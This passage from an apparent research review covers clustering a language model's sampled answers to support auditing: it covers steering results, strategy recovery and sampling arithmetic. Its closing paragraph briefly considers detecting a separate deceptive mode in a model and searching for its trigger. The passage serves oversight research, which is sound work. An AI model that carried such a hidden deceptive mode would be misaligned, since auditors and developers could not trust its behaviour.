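Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, come closer to the auditor's problem because they cluster a model's own answers without labels. They sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They described each answer by its meaning and by how features of the question contributed to its words. Their method splits a cluster when the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty for adding another cluster.

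Cho and colleagues' clusters had a lower combined error in meaning and mechanism than k-means clusters in 94% of comparisons at a similar level of detail. This is unsurprising, since their method minimizes both errors and each k-means version used only one of the two descriptions. The steering results are more informative. They strengthened or weakened the features typical of a cluster and measured whether this shifted the model towards that cluster's answers. Steering strength correlated with this shift at about 0.2 to 0.35, compared with −0.13 to 0.05 for clusters based on meaning alone. The effect is real but modest, and it could also occur along a gradual direction.

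The clusters sometimes reflected presentation rather than content. For a question about who sang a particular song, the three broadest clusters differed in formatting and amount of detail, while the artists named varied widely within each. An auditor looking for false answers would find them in all three. A stricter setting gave five clusters, and a still stricter one gave nine.

### Recovering known strategies and tasks

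Two further studies tested clustering against known labels. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan, 2025) clustered training examples by their gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's weights. The data mixed mathematical solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Clustering separated the two models' solutions with an F1 score of 98.7%, where 100% is perfect. The two models may have distinctive writing styles, so this result doesn't show that the clusters reflect different ways of solving problems.

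Researchers have used such clusters to train models that can be told which cluster's approach to follow, then divided the models' attempts evenly among the clusters. This improved results by up to 10% on a mathematics dataset without labels. In an earlier experiment with two known search strategies, dividing the training data at random sometimes helped too, though no more than dividing it by the true strategy. A gain on unlabelled data is therefore weak evidence that the clusters correspond to real strategies.

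Wu and Varshney (2025), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, addressed the problem of similar wording more directly. They trained a small model on 50 artificial tasks, averaging 152 instructions each. Some instructions differed by only one word from an instruction for another task. The model's activations still grouped mainly by task, so similar wording can't fully explain the clusters.

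They then tested five open language models on 16 ordinary tasks in three categories: knowledge, language and translation. At each model's best layer, clusters matched the categories with F1 scores between 0.887 and 0.959. However, they used the labels to choose that layer. The categories also differ in subject matter, and this part of the study lacked the near-identical instructions that made the artificial tests convincing.

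### Whether the auditor needs discrete modes

An arbitrary division can still help the auditor decide what to read. Suppose there is time to read 500 of the 10,000 responses, and 40 are strange in the same way. A random sample has a 13% chance of missing all 40. If the tree has 250 leaves of 40 responses each, the auditor can read two from every leaf, which is certain to find the strange responses if they fill one leaf. If they are split evenly between two leaves, the chance of missing them is 6%. The strange responses have to be close together for this to help, but there doesn't have to be a gap between them and the other responses.

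Arbitrary borders also work for tracking changes, much as age bands do in a census. If the share of responses in one leaf doubles after a model update, the responses have changed, whether or not the leaf is a mode. The auditor has to assign new responses to the old leaves, because rebuilding the tree could move the borders.

Discreteness matters more when the auditor generalizes from a few responses to a whole branch. If the chance of a harmful answer rises steadily from 0% to 10% across a branch, an auditor who samples only near the centre will estimate a risk of about 5%, half the risk at the far end. An alarm that goes off at the branch's border would also treat nearly identical responses on either side of it differently.

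Requiring discreteness is most justified when someone wants to report that a model has a separate mode, such as a deceptive one, because developers might then search for a trigger or try to remove the mechanism behind it. If the behaviour varies gradually, there may be no separate mechanism to find. The interpolation test takes many model runs per pair of responses, so it makes sense to use the tree first to choose which responses to read, and then run the test only on branches where the result would change what the developers do.
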